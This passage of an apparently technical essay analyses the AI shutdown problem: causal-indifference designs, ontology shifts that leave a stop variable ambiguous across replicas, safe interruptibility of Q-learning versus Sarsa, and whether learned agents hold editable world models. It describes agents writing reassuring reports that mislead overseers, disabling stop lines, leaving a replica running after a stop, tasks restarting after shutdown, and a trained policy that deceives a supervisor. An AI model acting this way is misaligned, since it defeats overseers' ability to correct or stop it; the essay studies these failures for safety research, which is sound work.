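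Suppose the agent has a fault in 30 per cent of runs. For the overseers, a sound run is worth 20, a faulty run costs 100 and a stop is worth 0. Plain reports disclose every fault, so the overseers stop the agent in 30 per cent of runs and gain 0.7 × 20 = 14 on average. Reassuring reports disclose only a third of the faults, which is why stops fall to 10 per cent. An all-clear report then comes from a sound run with probability 0.7 and from a faulty one with probability 0.2, so letting the agent continue after an all-clear is worth

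(0.7 × 20 − 0.2 × 100) / 0.9 ≈ −6.7

Vigilant overseers would stop the agent after every all-clear. Overseers who believe the reports are not vigilant, and they lose 6 on average.

If a faulty run loses only 20, continuing after an all-clear is worth about 11, and the same trusting overseers now count as vigilant. They still gain only 10 on average, compared with 14 under plain reports. Vigilance therefore does not require the agent to keep its overseers well informed. Overseers who know nothing can be vigilant by always requesting a stop, though they get no work out of the agent.

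In their proof for causal indifference, Carey and Everitt derive only obedience from the formula. They assume that once the penalty k is large enough, every policy that maximises the formula ensures vigilance and is "cautious", meaning that shutting down would not leave people worse off than a neutral level. Without caution, an agent could make itself indispensable, for instance by taking over a hospital's power supply, and vigilant overseers would then rightly leave it running.

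The formula itself gives little reason to expect vigilance. Suppose that writing an accurate report lowers the agent's score under "no request" from 100 to 99. Under "request", the agent shuts down properly either way, so the report earns nothing and the agent doesn't write it. Accurate and misleading reports both affect the outcome by changing the chance of a request, so the intervention that removes the reward for deceiving the overseers also removes the reward for informing them. This is true even if the causal graph is complete. If the graph also lacks the arrow from reports to overseers, selection in training may determine what the reports are like.

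A designer could include the quality of reports in the reward for the normal task. Somebody would then have to judge the reports, and the agent would gain from reports that the judge likes, as in the booking experiment.

### Attempts to restore vigilance

Carey and Everitt list several methods that might help. AI advisers could debate the agent's plan in front of the overseers. The agent could learn to explain the consequences of its plans. Indifference methods could remove its incentive to lie, and interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, could detect lies.

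Debate depends on how well people judge what AI systems tell them. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants discussed questions with assistants that differed in how often they argued for false answers. Participants noticed the difference, rating the frequency of errors on a scale from 1 to 7 at 3.0 for the most reliable assistant and 5.6 for the least. They were worse at telling whether an assistant was mistaken or had been told to mislead them. On the final question, 51 per cent were right before the conversation and 47 per cent after it. This suggests that noticing an adviser's errors does not protect people from them, though opposing advisers might do better than a single one.

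Having the agent explain its plans helps only against influence on the overseers that its model includes, because the agent can't disclose an effect it doesn't predict. Making the agent indifferent to lying has a similar limitation. It removes a motive to mislead, but selection can favour misleading reports even without that motive.

Interpretability tools might find influence that isn't part of any plan, but the evidence so far is discouraging. Wen and colleagues tested a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activity as input. The probe had detected a planted flaw almost perfectly, but it did no better than chance at detecting the misleading answers that they attributed to RLHF. The disputed training setup weakens this result too.

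Constrained optimisation would require vigilance directly, but the definition of vigilance contains the humans' true utility function. A designer who could write that function down could have the agent maximise it and would have much less need for a stop button. Carey and Everitt therefore expect designers to rely on approximations, some of which will fall short because the guarantee requires vigilance with probability one. Even fully vigilant overseers would permit some manipulation. In Carey and Everitt's example, an agent cures cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power, and vigilant overseers let it continue because the net effect is positive.

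Designers can also look for unmodelled channels by experiment. If they randomly assign plain reports to 100 runs and reassuring reports to another 100, they should see about 30 stops with the plain reports and 10 with the reassuring ones, a gap too large to attribute to chance. They can then add the missing arrow to the model or have a separate system write the reports. The experiment tests only the features they think to vary, and an average over all overseers could hide an effect on the few who are easiest to persuade.

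## When the agent's concepts change

Some discoveries only add a missing arrow to the agent's world model, but others cause an ontology shift, which is a change in the model's basic concepts or variables rather than in what the agent believes about them. If the agent learns that its overseers order a stop in 40 per cent of runs instead of 30, it updates a number, and the designer's edit still works. If it learns that the "machine" it runs on is a cluster of computers, each with its own stop signal, the variable that the designer edited may vanish or have several possible successors. An agent that starts with the right stop variable can therefore lose it later.

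Wentworth and Lorell set this problem aside in *A Shutdown Problem Proposal*. They ask how to ensure that the two subagents agree on what counts as a press, so that their bets on it pay out properly, and that this notion matches the operator's. They also ask whether intervening on a concept as abstract as "the button" would have the effect the designers intend, and whether all of this would still hold as the agent learns more. A commenter agreed that these are among the central remaining problems. Other causal designs face the same questions, except the one about subagents agreeing. Soares and colleagues originally wanted programmers to keep their ability to shut a system down as it evolves, a requirement that Thorstad leaves out of the narrower version of the problem.

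### Carrying a goal into a new model

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011), an early formal treatment, considers an agent whose goal refers to things in its old model. For example, its task might be to keep a room at a certain temperature, which its model defines by the movement of atoms. If a quantum model with no atoms in it replaces the old one, the goal no longer refers to anything. De Blanc rejects defining the goal by the agent's sensor readings, which don't change with the model, because designers care about the world and the readings are only a proxy for it.

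De Blanc's method translates the goal. It looks for a function φ that assigns to each state of the new model a probability distribution over states of the old one. The agent then scores a new state by the average utility of the old states it corresponds to:

U_new = U_old ∘ φ

To find φ, the method also needs a function ψ that translates from the old model to the new. De Blanc writes ψ as φ⁻¹, although it need not be an exact inverse. A good pair of functions lets each model simulate the other. For example, one can translate a new state into the old model, predict the result of an action there, translate the result back, and compare it with the new model's prediction. A search program adjusts φ and ψ to minimize the mismatches for every action and for the sensor readings.

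In the test case, the agent thinks a corridor has four squares. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and it wants to stand at the right end. Then it learns that the corridor has five squares. The best translation matches each old end with the same end of the new corridor and splits the new middle square about evenly between the two old inner squares. The agent still wants to stand at the right end, which is sensible.

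Scoring a state requires only φ, but a shutdown design that intervenes on an old variable also needs ψ, because the agent has to turn an old setting into a new one. In de Blanc's result, the second of the four old squares becomes the second of the five new ones with probability 0.72, the third with 0.27 and the first with 0.01. The instruction "Put the agent in the second square", which was precise in the old model, therefore has three possible meanings in the new one.

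De Blanc calls the method ad hoc. It covers only models with a finite number of states and takes too much computation for large ones. Even in the corridor, the search produced several different translations, and the published one is the best from ten runs.

### Coarse settings with several meanings

Medical researchers met the same difficulty with cholesterol. They once treated total cholesterol as a cause of heart disease, but it is the sum of LDL, which raises the risk, and HDL, which lowers it. Spirtes and Scheines, in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, work through a hypothetical version in which LDL and HDL are each either high or low. "Medium" total cholesterol can mean high HDL with low LDL, which gives a 10 per cent chance of heart disease, or the reverse, which gives 80 per cent. Setting total cholesterol to medium therefore has no single effect.

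They list some honest ways to answer the question of what the intervention does: report the whole range of possible effects, average over them using prior probabilities, or reply "can't tell". The misleading answer is to report one possible effect as if it were the only one. A randomised trial would give this misleading answer, because its results would not show that the effect depended on how the doctors changed the cholesterol.

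Sometimes the ambiguity is harmless. In a second version of the example, both kinds of medium cholesterol give a 30 per cent chance of heart disease, so the ambiguous instruction still has a definite effect on heart disease. The same instruction can have an indefinite effect on another disease that depends only on HDL.

Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, define when a coarse causal model agrees with a fine one. Let τ be the rule that summarises fine states X as coarse states Y, and let ω match each fine intervention i with a coarse one. The models agree if, for every intervention that the fine model allows,

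P(τ(X) | do(i)) = P(Y | do(ω(i)))

Intervening on the details and then summarising must give the same result as intervening on the summary. Total cholesterol fails this test because diets that raise it by the same amount can have opposite effects on the heart.

Whether two models agree depends on which interventions are possible, so adding one can break the agreement. *Abstracting Causal Models* (2018) gives the example of a coarse model that records only the total vote of each group of voters. The model works as long as nobody intervenes on a single voter, because such a change has no clear counterpart in it. A stop variable can fail in the same way when engineers add a new kind of stop order, even if the agent was right about everything before.

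*Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (Xia and Bareinboim, 2025) calls the underlying requirement the abstract invariance condition. Two fine-grained values may share a coarse value only if they have the same downstream effects. People usually assume this condition holds, because checking it requires the true fine-grained model. When it fails, the paper treats a coarse intervention as a probability distribution over the fine-grained interventions it could represent. *The Causal Information Bottleneck and Optimal Causal Variable Abstractions* (2024) takes a similar approach and notes that someone still has to choose the prior probabilities. Using a distribution makes the coarse intervention mathematically well defined, but an overseer who gives an order may not mean the average effect.

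### Two replicas behind one stop variable

Suppose the agent in the running example has a variable for whether the overseers' console has sent a stop message. It then learns that it runs as two replicas, A and B, which each do half the job, each with its own line from the console. The old variable was on if the console had sent a stop message to either replica.

| Old value | Possible meaning in the new model | What keeps running |
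|---|---|---|
| Not sent | Message to neither replica | Everything |
| Sent | Message to A only | B, half the system |
| Sent | Message to B only | A, half the system |
| Sent | Message to both | Nothing |

An agent that plans only under "not sent", such as Holtman's, happens to avoid the problem here because "not sent" has a single meaning. If the edit sets both messages to "not sent", the agent again compares 100 with 95 and leaves the lines alone. If the old variable had meant "the whole system has received a stop message", "not sent" would have had three meanings and "sent" only one.

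The edit still has to reach both messages. Suppose the software that carries the stop variable from one model to the next attaches it only to A's message. In the planning model, A always finishes its half of the job, worth 50, while B receives a stop with probability 0.3. The agent expects 50 + 0.7 × 50 = 85 if it leaves B's line alone and 95 if it disables the line, so it disables the line.

Causal indifference also plans under "sent", so it has to deal with the ambiguity directly. Let shutdown code subtract 1 from the normal score for each replica that has it, and let the penalty k be 20 if any replica that receives a stop message keeps running. The total score for each plan then depends on what "sent" means:

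| Shutdown code installed in | Sent to A only | Sent to B only | Sent to both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither replica | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| A only | 99 | 79 | 79 |
| B only | 79 | 99 | 79 |
| Both | 98 | 98 | 98 |

If the planning model translates "sent" as "sent to A only", the agent installs the code only in A, which saves a point, and still counts as perfectly prepared. When the overseers order the whole system to stop, B keeps running.

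Averaging over the meanings helps only if the probabilities are suitable. Suppose the designer takes them from past records, in which 97 per cent of stops were maintenance stops for A alone. Installing the code only in A is then worth 99 − 0.03 × 20 = 98.4, which still beats the 98 for installing it in both replicas. A penalty of 100 instead of 20 would reverse the ranking, but the designer would have to know that it needed to be so large. Scoring each plan by its worst meaning needs no probabilities and ranks installing the code in both replicas first, with 98 against 79 or 80 for the other plans. But the list of meanings must be complete, and one far-fetched meaning on it could make the agent use a lot of resources preparing for it.

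The answer changes again under Carey and Everitt's stricter definition of shutdown, which includes subagents. If B counts as part of the system, a message to A alone must halt B as well, so the agent has a reason to make each replica pass the order on. This would be safe in an emergency, but the overseers could no longer take just one replica offline for repairs.

The two-subagent design can also fail if the subagents disagree about what counts as pressing the button. Suppose the subagent that pursues the normal task counts the button as pressed only if both replicas receive the order, while the shutdown subagent counts an order to either one. If the overseers order only replica A to stop, each subagent concludes that it has won the bet and is entitled to control the system.

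### Delegated work and systems that need a handover

If each of an agent's n parts may or may not receive a stop order, "sent" has 2ⁿ − 1 possible meanings: 3 for two parts and 1,023 for ten. Many of the parts may not be copies of the agent. *Safe AI Evaluation* (Lu, 2026) describes agents in test environments that delegate work to other agents, schedule future actions and start programs that run independently. Saved instructions or changed settings can also restart the work after the agent has stopped.

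Stopping the agent can cause new activity. In Lu's example, a program starts a task when it no longer receives a regular signal from the agent. A model with a single variable for "the agent has stopped" would predict that all activity ends. To stop everything, the overseers must disable the waiting task before they stop the agent.

Lu proposes a shutdown controller that works from protected records of everything each agent has started. It cancels running and pending tasks, disables schedules and withdraws access. An independent verifier then checks for remaining processes, tasks and permissions. This replaces the general concept of shutdown with a list of conditions that the verifier can check without understanding the agent's plans. The list depends on the accuracy of the records, and if they are incomplete, the controller may have to interrupt unrelated work. It also may not be able to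 undo what an agent has already done to someone else's systems.

It can also be unclear which copies belong on the list. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which deals with legal liability, argues that an agent with a coherent set of goals may consist of more than a model's weights, the numbers learned in training. It may also need shared memory, a particular context or a swarm of subagents, so two copies of the same weights might be separate agents. The paper proposes holding a legal unit, the "A-corp", responsible for all the copies within it, whatever each copy's goals. Overseers could likewise decide in advance which copies and helpers a stop order covers, so that the agent doesn't have to work out which ones are part of itself.

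Coarse variables also cause problems when replicas are stopped in stages. Suppose there are two replicas, A and B, and the world model records only how many are running. Stopping A sets this number to one, and then stopping B sets it to zero. In the real system the second order adds to the first, but in the coarse model the two settings contradict each other. Rubenstein and colleagues exclude such mismatches by requiring that if one intervention can follow another in the fine model, it can also do so in the coarse one. Without this requirement, an agent planning under "one replica running" would treat the remaining replica as certain to stay on, and would have no reason to prepare for the order to stop it.

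Some systems shouldn't stop immediately. An agent that runs a hospital's power supply may need to hand over control first, and Lu requires a trusted replacement to take over any service that must continue. Thorstad's definition allows for this because the shutdown behaviour it requires depends on the circumstances. The meaning of "shutdown" also affects whether an agent passes Carey and Everitt's test of caution, which is whether people can shut it down without harm. The hospital agent fails if shutdown means cutting the power immediately, but may pass if it means handing over control and then stopping.

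The definition then needs a deadline. Without one, an agent that never completed its handover would never count as disobeying. The definition also needs someone other than the agent to decide whether the replacement is ready. If the agent learns a finer concept of "ready" that takes account of rare faults in the replacement, it might delay its shutdown for a long time while still following its instructions as it understands them.

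### Re-deriving the mapping after each update

The most direct answer is to search for a new translation whenever the model changes, as de Blanc does, and then apply the designer's edit to the stop variable's counterpart in the new model. This assumes that the two models are similar enough in structure for the search to find a match, and that the variable that best matches the stop variable in structure also has the same meaning.

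The second assumption fails for the replicas. De Blanc requires the translation to depend only on the structure of the models, not on the names of the states. If A and B are identical in structure, nothing favours translating "sent" as a message to one rather than the other. Structure also doesn't show whether the overseers want half the system to stop or all of it, so they have to specify that themselves.

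Researchers can at least measure how badly a coarse model fits. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) derives an error score that compares a coarse intervention with one of the fine interventions it might stand for. Suppose the coarse model predicts that everything halts once the message is "sent". The error is zero when both replicas receive the message and large when only one does. An agent could compute this error after each update and alert the overseers if it was large for any fine intervention that the coarse one might stand for.

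For a stop variable, the largest error matters more than the average. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) considers a form of approximate agreement based on the mean squared error over a fixed distribution of fine interventions. If 99 per cent of that distribution consists of orders to both replicas, the average will be small even if the coarse model is entirely wrong about the rest. A planner that gains from partial stops may then choose plans that make them common, just as it finds the exceptions to a proxy.

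### Concepts that different models share

If the old and new models had to share certain concepts, a designer could define the stop variable in terms of those and avoid the translation problem. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove a result of this kind. A latent is a variable that a model uses to explain its observations but that nobody observes directly. It is natural over two observations if it meets two conditions:

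- Mediation: once the latent is known, the observations are independent of each other.
- Redundancy: either observation alone is enough to determine the latent.

The temperature of a gas in equilibrium is approximately natural over two distant parts of the gas. The temperature can be determined from either part, and once it is known, the detailed state of one part provides almost no information about the other. The theorem applies to two agents that make the same predictions about the observations and whose latents both satisfy mediation. The first agent can guarantee that its latent is a function of the second agent's, whatever latent the second uses, if and only if its own latent is natural. The theorem holds approximately when its conditions hold approximately.

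Suppose the two observations are the logs of replicas A and B. If every stop order goes to both replicas, overseers' orders can be identified from either log, and the logs have nothing else in common. "Order sent" is then natural, and any later model that predicts the same logs and explains their connection must contain enough information to determine whether an order was sent.

Orders to a single replica break redundancy, because A's log doesn't show an order that went only to B. But the break may look small. Suppose the overseers order a stop in 30 per cent of runs, and a tenth of those orders go to one replica, equally often A or B. Reading one log then reduces an observer's average uncertainty about whether the overseers sent any order from 0.88 bits to about 0.1 bits. "Order sent" is still roughly natural, but the error consists of the partial stops, which are the cases the designer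 needs to tell apart.

Natural latents don't always exist. The theorem also assumes that the old and new models make the same predictions about the two observations, but agents often change their concepts because the old predictions were wrong. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* shows that nearly equal predictions aren't enough. In its example, one agent is almost certain that a channel copies a million bits perfectly, and another is almost certain that the output is unrelated to the input. Each gives the other's view a probability of about 2⁻⁵⁰, so about 50 bits of evidence would be enough to move either agent to the other's view. Yet the first agent's natural latent contains a million bits and the second's contains none.

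The post offers a partial repair that builds the latents by randomly redrawing each observation given the others. In the example, the two agents then agree to within about 100 bits on what each value of the latent implies about the observations. The general bound is weaker and gets worse as the number of variables grows. One commenter doubted that the original result was a defect, since a short report of a decisive experiment can change scientists' concepts too. That may be right for science, but after such a change a designer still needs to know what in the agent's new model corresponds to the stop variable.

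*(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* is about how to replace latents that include some randomness of their own with definite functions of the observations. The original proof contained a mistake, but a computer-checked proof from August 2026 shows that the replacement's total error is at most 1,771 times the original latent's. Later work reduced this factor to 96. Even so, if the original latent's error is 0.01 bits, the replacement's is only guaranteed to be at most 0.96 bits, which is nearly as much information as a yes-or-no variable can hold (1 bit).

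A deeper limitation is that these theorems are about information, while a shutdown intervention depends on cause and effect. The log entry that the designer earlier mistook for the stop signal would count as equivalent to the signal, because each is a function of the other, even though setting the entry does not cause a shutdown. A commenter on the tiny-mixtures post suggested a measure of the difference between models that accounts for interventions. Until a theorem uses such a measure, a shared concept can narrow the search for the stop variable, but engineers still have to test what happens when they set that variable.

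### Halting when the mapping is uncertain

The agent could instead act on the answer "can't tell" by halting until its overseers have settled the translation. Spirtes and Scheines's harmless case suggests a less disruptive version, in which the agent halts only if it would choose different plans under the possible meanings of the stop variable, and otherwise carries on while it waits for an answer. In the replica example it would have to halt, because under one meaning it would install shutdown code in A alone and under another it would install the code in both.

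This works only if the agent notices the ambiguity. While its model has a single stop variable, the agent has no alternative meanings to compare, and stops that have always gone to both replicas will look normal. The halt therefore protects only against shifts the agent detects, and it comes too late to prevent damage done while the old concept seemed adequate.

The rule can also give the agent a reason to avoid learning. Suppose inspecting its own hardware has a 10 per cent chance of revealing a second replica and triggering a halt, which would reduce the score from 100 to 0. An ordinary planner would give up as much as 10 points to avoid the inspection. Holtman's approach would remove this direct incentive by leaving the interlock out of the planning model, as it does the others. But the designer would then have to keep track of one more part of the model when the agent's concepts change.

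Finally, "halt" has to have a definite meaning even when the meaning of "stop" is in doubt. An agent that is unsure whether it consists of one replica or two is also unsure what halting itself involves. Engineers can avoid relying on the agent's concepts by specifying the fallback in physical terms, such as cutting the power to a specific list of computers. They would have to update the list whenever the agent started work on another machine, and for the hospital they would need a replacement already running before they could use the fallback.

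## Agents without an explicit causal graph

Engineers can keep a list of computers to switch off without understanding the agent that runs on them, but to edit a planning model they have to find the stop variable in the agent's world model and change it. If the agent's behaviour comes from a trained network, they have no labelled stop variable to find, only weights that turn inputs into actions. The network also has no separate planner that must choose actions using the model the designers supply, so even a correct edit might not change the agent's behaviour.

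Whether such a network has a world model depends partly on how the term is defined. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that researchers use it for predictive models, video generators and learned simulators, and that some would count a policy as implicitly containing a world model. For a shutdown design, the more useful questions are whether the agent has the relevant causal knowledge, whether designers can find it, and whether the agent acts on it.

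| Condition | What it would mean for the stop line |
|---|---|
| The agent has the knowledge | Its choices fit a world in which the signal, not the log entry, halts the machine |
| Designers can find it | They can point to the part of the network that represents the signal |
| The agent acts on it | Changing that part changes whether the agent disables the line |

Holtman's planner meets all three conditions by construction. A network needs separate evidence for each, and the main mathematical results concern only the first.

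### What robust agents must have learned

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, consider an agent that makes one decision to maximise one utility, which the analyst knows. They test it under local interventions, which change a variable without regard to any other variable, for example by fixing its value or swapping "on" and "off". A mixture of interventions picks one at random with known probabilities. Their theorem assumes that:

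- each variable has finitely many values, and the set of variables includes every common cause;
- the agent's decision does not affect any variable that influences the utility;
- the best decision depends on how likely the various states of the environment are;
- the agent decides optimally after every mixture of local interventions, given a description of the mixture.

For almost all such problems, the agent's choices then determine the causal graph and probabilities for all the variables that affect the utility. The exceptions are finely tuned cases, such as a variable that changes the spread of the utility but never its average.

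An agent's choices can reveal causes. Suppose an agent wins 1 for correctly predicting whether a machine will halt, and it has to bet before it sees the machine or the log. The machine halts with probability 0.3, so the agent bets that it will keep running. An experimenter then announces that they will force a halt with probability w and otherwise leave the machine alone. The probability of a halt becomes w + (1 − w) × 0.3, which exceeds one half when w is above 2/7. Anyone who sees the agent change its bet at 2/7 can calculate the original probability of 0.3.

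If the experimenter also writes a false stop in the log, the agent still changes its bet at 2/7, because the log has no effect on the machine. If the experimenter sends a real stop signal, the agent bets on a halt even when w is zero. Its bets therefore distinguish the effect of the signal from that of the log entry, which a record of past stops could not do.

A second theorem covers imperfect agents. If the agent's expected utility falls short of the best possible by at most δ after every such change, its choices determine an approximate causal model. For small δ, the errors in the model's probabilities grow in proportion to δ, and the model may omit weak causal links. A third theorem is the converse, that a good enough causal model is enough to make good decisions after these changes.

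The 2024 theorems assume that the agent's decision does not affect its surroundings, which is a serious restriction for shutdown. They do not cover an agent that can disable its stop line, because that decision affects whether the agent is still running, which affects its reward. Richens and Everitt expected that they could drop the assumption, which mainly simplifies the proofs. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later result for agents whose decisions do affect their surroundings.

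### What agents with many goals must have learned

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) varies the agent's goals instead of its surroundings, and lets the agent's actions change the world. It assumes that the environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, that its rules stay the same, and that the agent can eventually get from any state to any other. The agent sees the whole state and uses a fixed rule to choose each action from its history and goal. A goal is a sequence of up to n subgoals, or a choice between such sequences. The agent's chance of achieving each goal must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

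Let P be the true probability that an action leads from one state to another. If n is greater than 1, an analyst who has only the agent's policy can calculate an estimate P̂ that satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

As in the bet, the analyst offers the agent a choice between two incompatible goals, and its choice shows which one it is more likely to achieve. With P = 0.3 and δ = 0.1, the error in the estimated probability is at most 0.22 for goals with 11 subgoals and 0.07 for goals with 101. So an agent that is good at long tasks must have learned a great deal about what its actions do. But even an optimal agent need not have learned any of these probabilities if it cares only about the state right after its first action.

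The guarantee is weak for rare events. If P is 0.001, the bound for 101 subgoals is about 0.005, nearly five times P. An agent could meet the standard without having learned that the event ever happens, and overseers may hope that stop orders are about that rare.

In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, every agent that Richens and colleagues trained failed completely at some goals, violating the theorem's assumption. A simplified version of the method still recovered the environment's rules with a low average error, which shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n. The theorem also does not cover agents that see only part of their surroundings, including any agent that cannot directly observe its overseers' thoughts. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) addresses that case.

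The most important gap for a stop variable concerns events in the same time step. Suppose a stop signal and its log entry always appear in the same step. To pursue its goals, an agent needs to predict that both will appear, but not which one causes the other. Almost any table of such predictions is consistent with either causal direction. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to changed surroundings takes strictly more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals in familiar ones. A very capable agent may therefore not have learned the causal difference between the signal and the log entry, and the designer's intervention depends on that difference.

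### From a theorem to a model that engineers can edit

Neither result shows how the agent makes its choices. Richens and colleagues state that they prove the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan. Their method also produces a copy of that model, so if engineers set the stop variable to "no stop" in the copy, the agent would behave as before. They could give the edited copy to a separate planner, but that would create a new agent of Holtman's type.

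The copy could still help find misspecification. If the analyst assumes the agent acts almost optimally according to its own beliefs, the same method recovers those beliefs instead of the true rules of the environment. Designers could then check whether the agent's model includes the phone to the technician, or whether the model predicts that the machinery will stay idle after a stop no matter what the agent does.

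Carey considers whether designers could shape a robust agent's incentives using what it has learned, and gives several reasons for doubt. Real systems can't respond well to every possible change, so they don't always have the causal model that the 2024 theorem guarantees for agents that can. For example, an agent might cope with forced halts but fail when someone falsifies the log. The agent's knowledge may also be spread over thousands or millions of weights, which makes it hard to read and harder to change. And a system redesigned to have safer incentives may perform worse than the original.

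Carey's other doubt concerns counterfactuals. The 2024 theorem gives answers to interventional questions, such as how often overseers would order a stop if the agent wrote plain reports. A counterfactual question is about a run that has already happened, such as whether the overseers who let the agent continue after a reassuring report would have stopped it if the report had been plain.

Two models can predict the same effects for every intervention but differ on whether a report's style changes an individual overseer's decision. Suppose half of all overseers order a stop after a plain report, and half do after a reassuring one. In one model, each overseer makes the same decision whatever the style. In the other, every overseer would make the opposite decision if the style changed. An experiment that assigns reports at random can't distinguish these models, because both predict that 50 per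 cent of overseers will order a stop after each kind of report.

Interventional knowledge is enough for causal indifference, but path-specific objectives also require knowing what the overseers would have believed in the same run if the agent had behaved differently. Carey points out that one can rule out an incentive from the graph alone, while measuring its strength requires answers to counterfactual questions or further assumptions.

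Designers can sometimes avoid reading the agent's model. Carey notes that for a recommender system, a good model of how users' preferences develop naturally would be enough.

### Prompts and rewards

The easiest way to change a language model's behavior is through the prompt. A designer could write, "Plan as though nobody will ever stop you." This differs from an intervention because the network receives the sentence as one more input, which it may treat as an instruction, as information about its situation or as a trick. If it treats the sentence as information, it can infer that the overseers are satisfied, which is the mistake that conditioning on "no stop" produces. If it follows the instruction faithfully, it may also ignore a real stop order, because there is no separate detector to halt the network.

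Designers could also change the reward, for example by rewarding the agent as much for a stopped run as for a finished one, although, as noted earlier, this also rewards the behaviour that led the overseers to stop it. Rewards are further limited because training can reinforce only what the agent does. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) studies when language models abandon a familiar action after it fails. Training on outcomes made the models switch more often where switching helped and less often where it didn't. But when the researchers made switching rare in the data the models first learned from, the same training made it rarer still.

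The same limit probably applies to stops, though the experiments did not include any. Reward cannot teach a model to halt properly if it never halts during training, or to disable the stop line if it never tries to. If the model disables the line once in every 1,000 attempts, it will do so about ten times in 10,000 attempts at the running example. Those ten attempts score 95 each, against an average of 70 for the rest, so training can reinforce disabling the line.

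### How the learning algorithm treats an interruption

An agent that learns from reward may learn to avoid interruptions even if nobody intended this. Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, describe a robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes in a warehouse and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a human shuts the robot down and takes it indoors. Trying to carry in a box therefore earns only 0.5 on average, less than sorting, even before counting the time it takes to go out, so the robot learns to stay inside. By interrupting the robot to protect it from rain, the human has in effect changed its task.

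Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's own behaviour, during which another policy, such as "stand still", determines its actions. They call a learning algorithm safely interruptible if the agent still learns to act optimally for a world in which nobody will interrupt it again, under some schedule that raises the probability of carrying out an interruption to 1. Such a schedule must exist for every rule about when to interrupt and every policy imposed during the interruption.

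Whether an algorithm passes can depend on one term in its learning rule. Q-learning and Sarsa both keep an estimate Q(s, a) of the future reward from taking action a in state s. After each step they move the estimate towards a target, where r is the immediate reward, γ is the weight on the future and s′ is the next state:

- Q-learning: r + γ max Q(s′, a′), using the best available next action a′
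- Sarsa: r + γ Q(s′, a′), using the next action a′ that the agent actually takes

In the running example with γ = 1, assume that a stop order replaces the agent's next action, "finish the job", with "halt". Q-learning's target always uses the better action, so it values leaving the stop line alone at 100 and disabling it at 95. Sarsa's target includes the forced halts, so it values leaving the line alone at 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 0 = 70. The Q-learner therefore leaves the line alone, while Sarsa disables it. Q-learning gives the same values as planning under "no stop", even though it has no causal graph to edit.

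Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and Sarsa is not. To repair Sarsa, they replace the forced action in the target with one drawn from the agent's own policy. The proofs require a finite environment in which the agent keeps trying every action in every state, so interruptions must not become certain too quickly. They also construct an idealised agent for all computable deterministic environments that is safely interruptible in a weaker sense. They leave open whether designers can easily fix every algorithm, and name policy-search methods as a doubtful case. They expect scheduled interruptions, such as one every night at 2 a.m., to need a different solution, because the agent should prepare for them.

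Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extend the analysis to any process that changes the agent's chosen action before the agent carries it out. They trained four kinds of learner in three small environments. In one, the agent can disable an off switch that sometimes holds it in place. In another, it can drink whisky for a small reward, but many of its moves then become random.

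The remaining environment has a simulated task and a real one, both with a flaw in the reward that the agent can exploit. Doing the task without exploiting the flaw earns 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, and exploiting it adds 1 to either. If the agent chooses the real task, a supervisor first simulates its policy. If the simulated agent exploits the flaw, the supervisor aborts the real run and the agent receives −3.

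| Learning algorithm | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky | Behaviour under the supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes | Chooses the real task, tries to exploit it and gets caught |
| Sarsa with its own next action | No | Yes | The same |
| Ordinary Sarsa | Yes | No | Stays in simulation and exploits the flaw there |
| Evolution strategies | Yes | No | Works honestly in simulation and exploits the real task |

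Evolution strategies search for whichever policy earns the most reward, without using the structure of the environment. In the supervised task, all 100 training runs ended with the deceptive policy, which earns the full reward of 3. Q-learning earned far less, but Langlois and Everitt call it arguably preferable because it makes the flaw in the reward obvious to the supervisor.

Earlier researchers had suggested that whether an algorithm ignores interruptions depends on whether it learns about the policy it is following, as Sarsa does, or about another policy, as Q-learning does. Langlois and Everitt reject this explanation because the modified Sarsa learns about its own policy and still ignores interruptions. The algorithm's response depends instead on the equation it ends up satisfying. Methods that simply maximise observed reward, including policy search methods of this kind, take account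 of every interruption.

As the whisky example shows, a learner that ignores a supervisor's override also ignores damage to its own controls. Designers can get both cases right only if they can choose which changes count as modified actions and which count as part of the environment. They can't always make that choice for a stop. If the overseers cut the power, the agent enters a state where it gets no further reward, and even a Q-learner averages over that state and arrives at 70.

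Neither paper tests language models. Training that scores a whole attempt by its outcome looks more like direct reward maximisation than like Q-learning, so it probably doesn't share Q-learning's indifference to interruptions. A developer who stops some attempts and scores them as failures may therefore teach the model to avoid being stopped.

### Training under simulated interventions

Designers can also build the intervention into the training environment. *Stop button* proposes this for an agent that learns a simulator of the world and trains its policy inside it. The simulator has one part for physical events and another for people's actions, and the two interact only through people's bodies. A designer can then replace the part for people without touching the rest. Each round of training uses two versions of a scenario:

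1. In the first version, people at some point want to press the stop button whatever the agent does. Training adjusts the policy to make it more likely that someone presses the button and the agent shuts down.
2. In the second version, nobody ever wants to press the button. Training adjusts the policy to do its normal task better.

People in the first version may start content and change their minds later, so the agent can't tell at first which version it is in. Since nothing it does affects what people want, training never rewards it for frightening or reassuring them. The finished policy needs no causal graph, but the simulator needs a variable for "wants to press the button", so the misspecification problem has moved from the agent's model to the simulator. The post adds that the simulated people must behave as real ones would, or the agent may learn to recognise only strange attempts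 to stop it. It also predicts that the agent will watch people obsessively for signs that they want to press the button.

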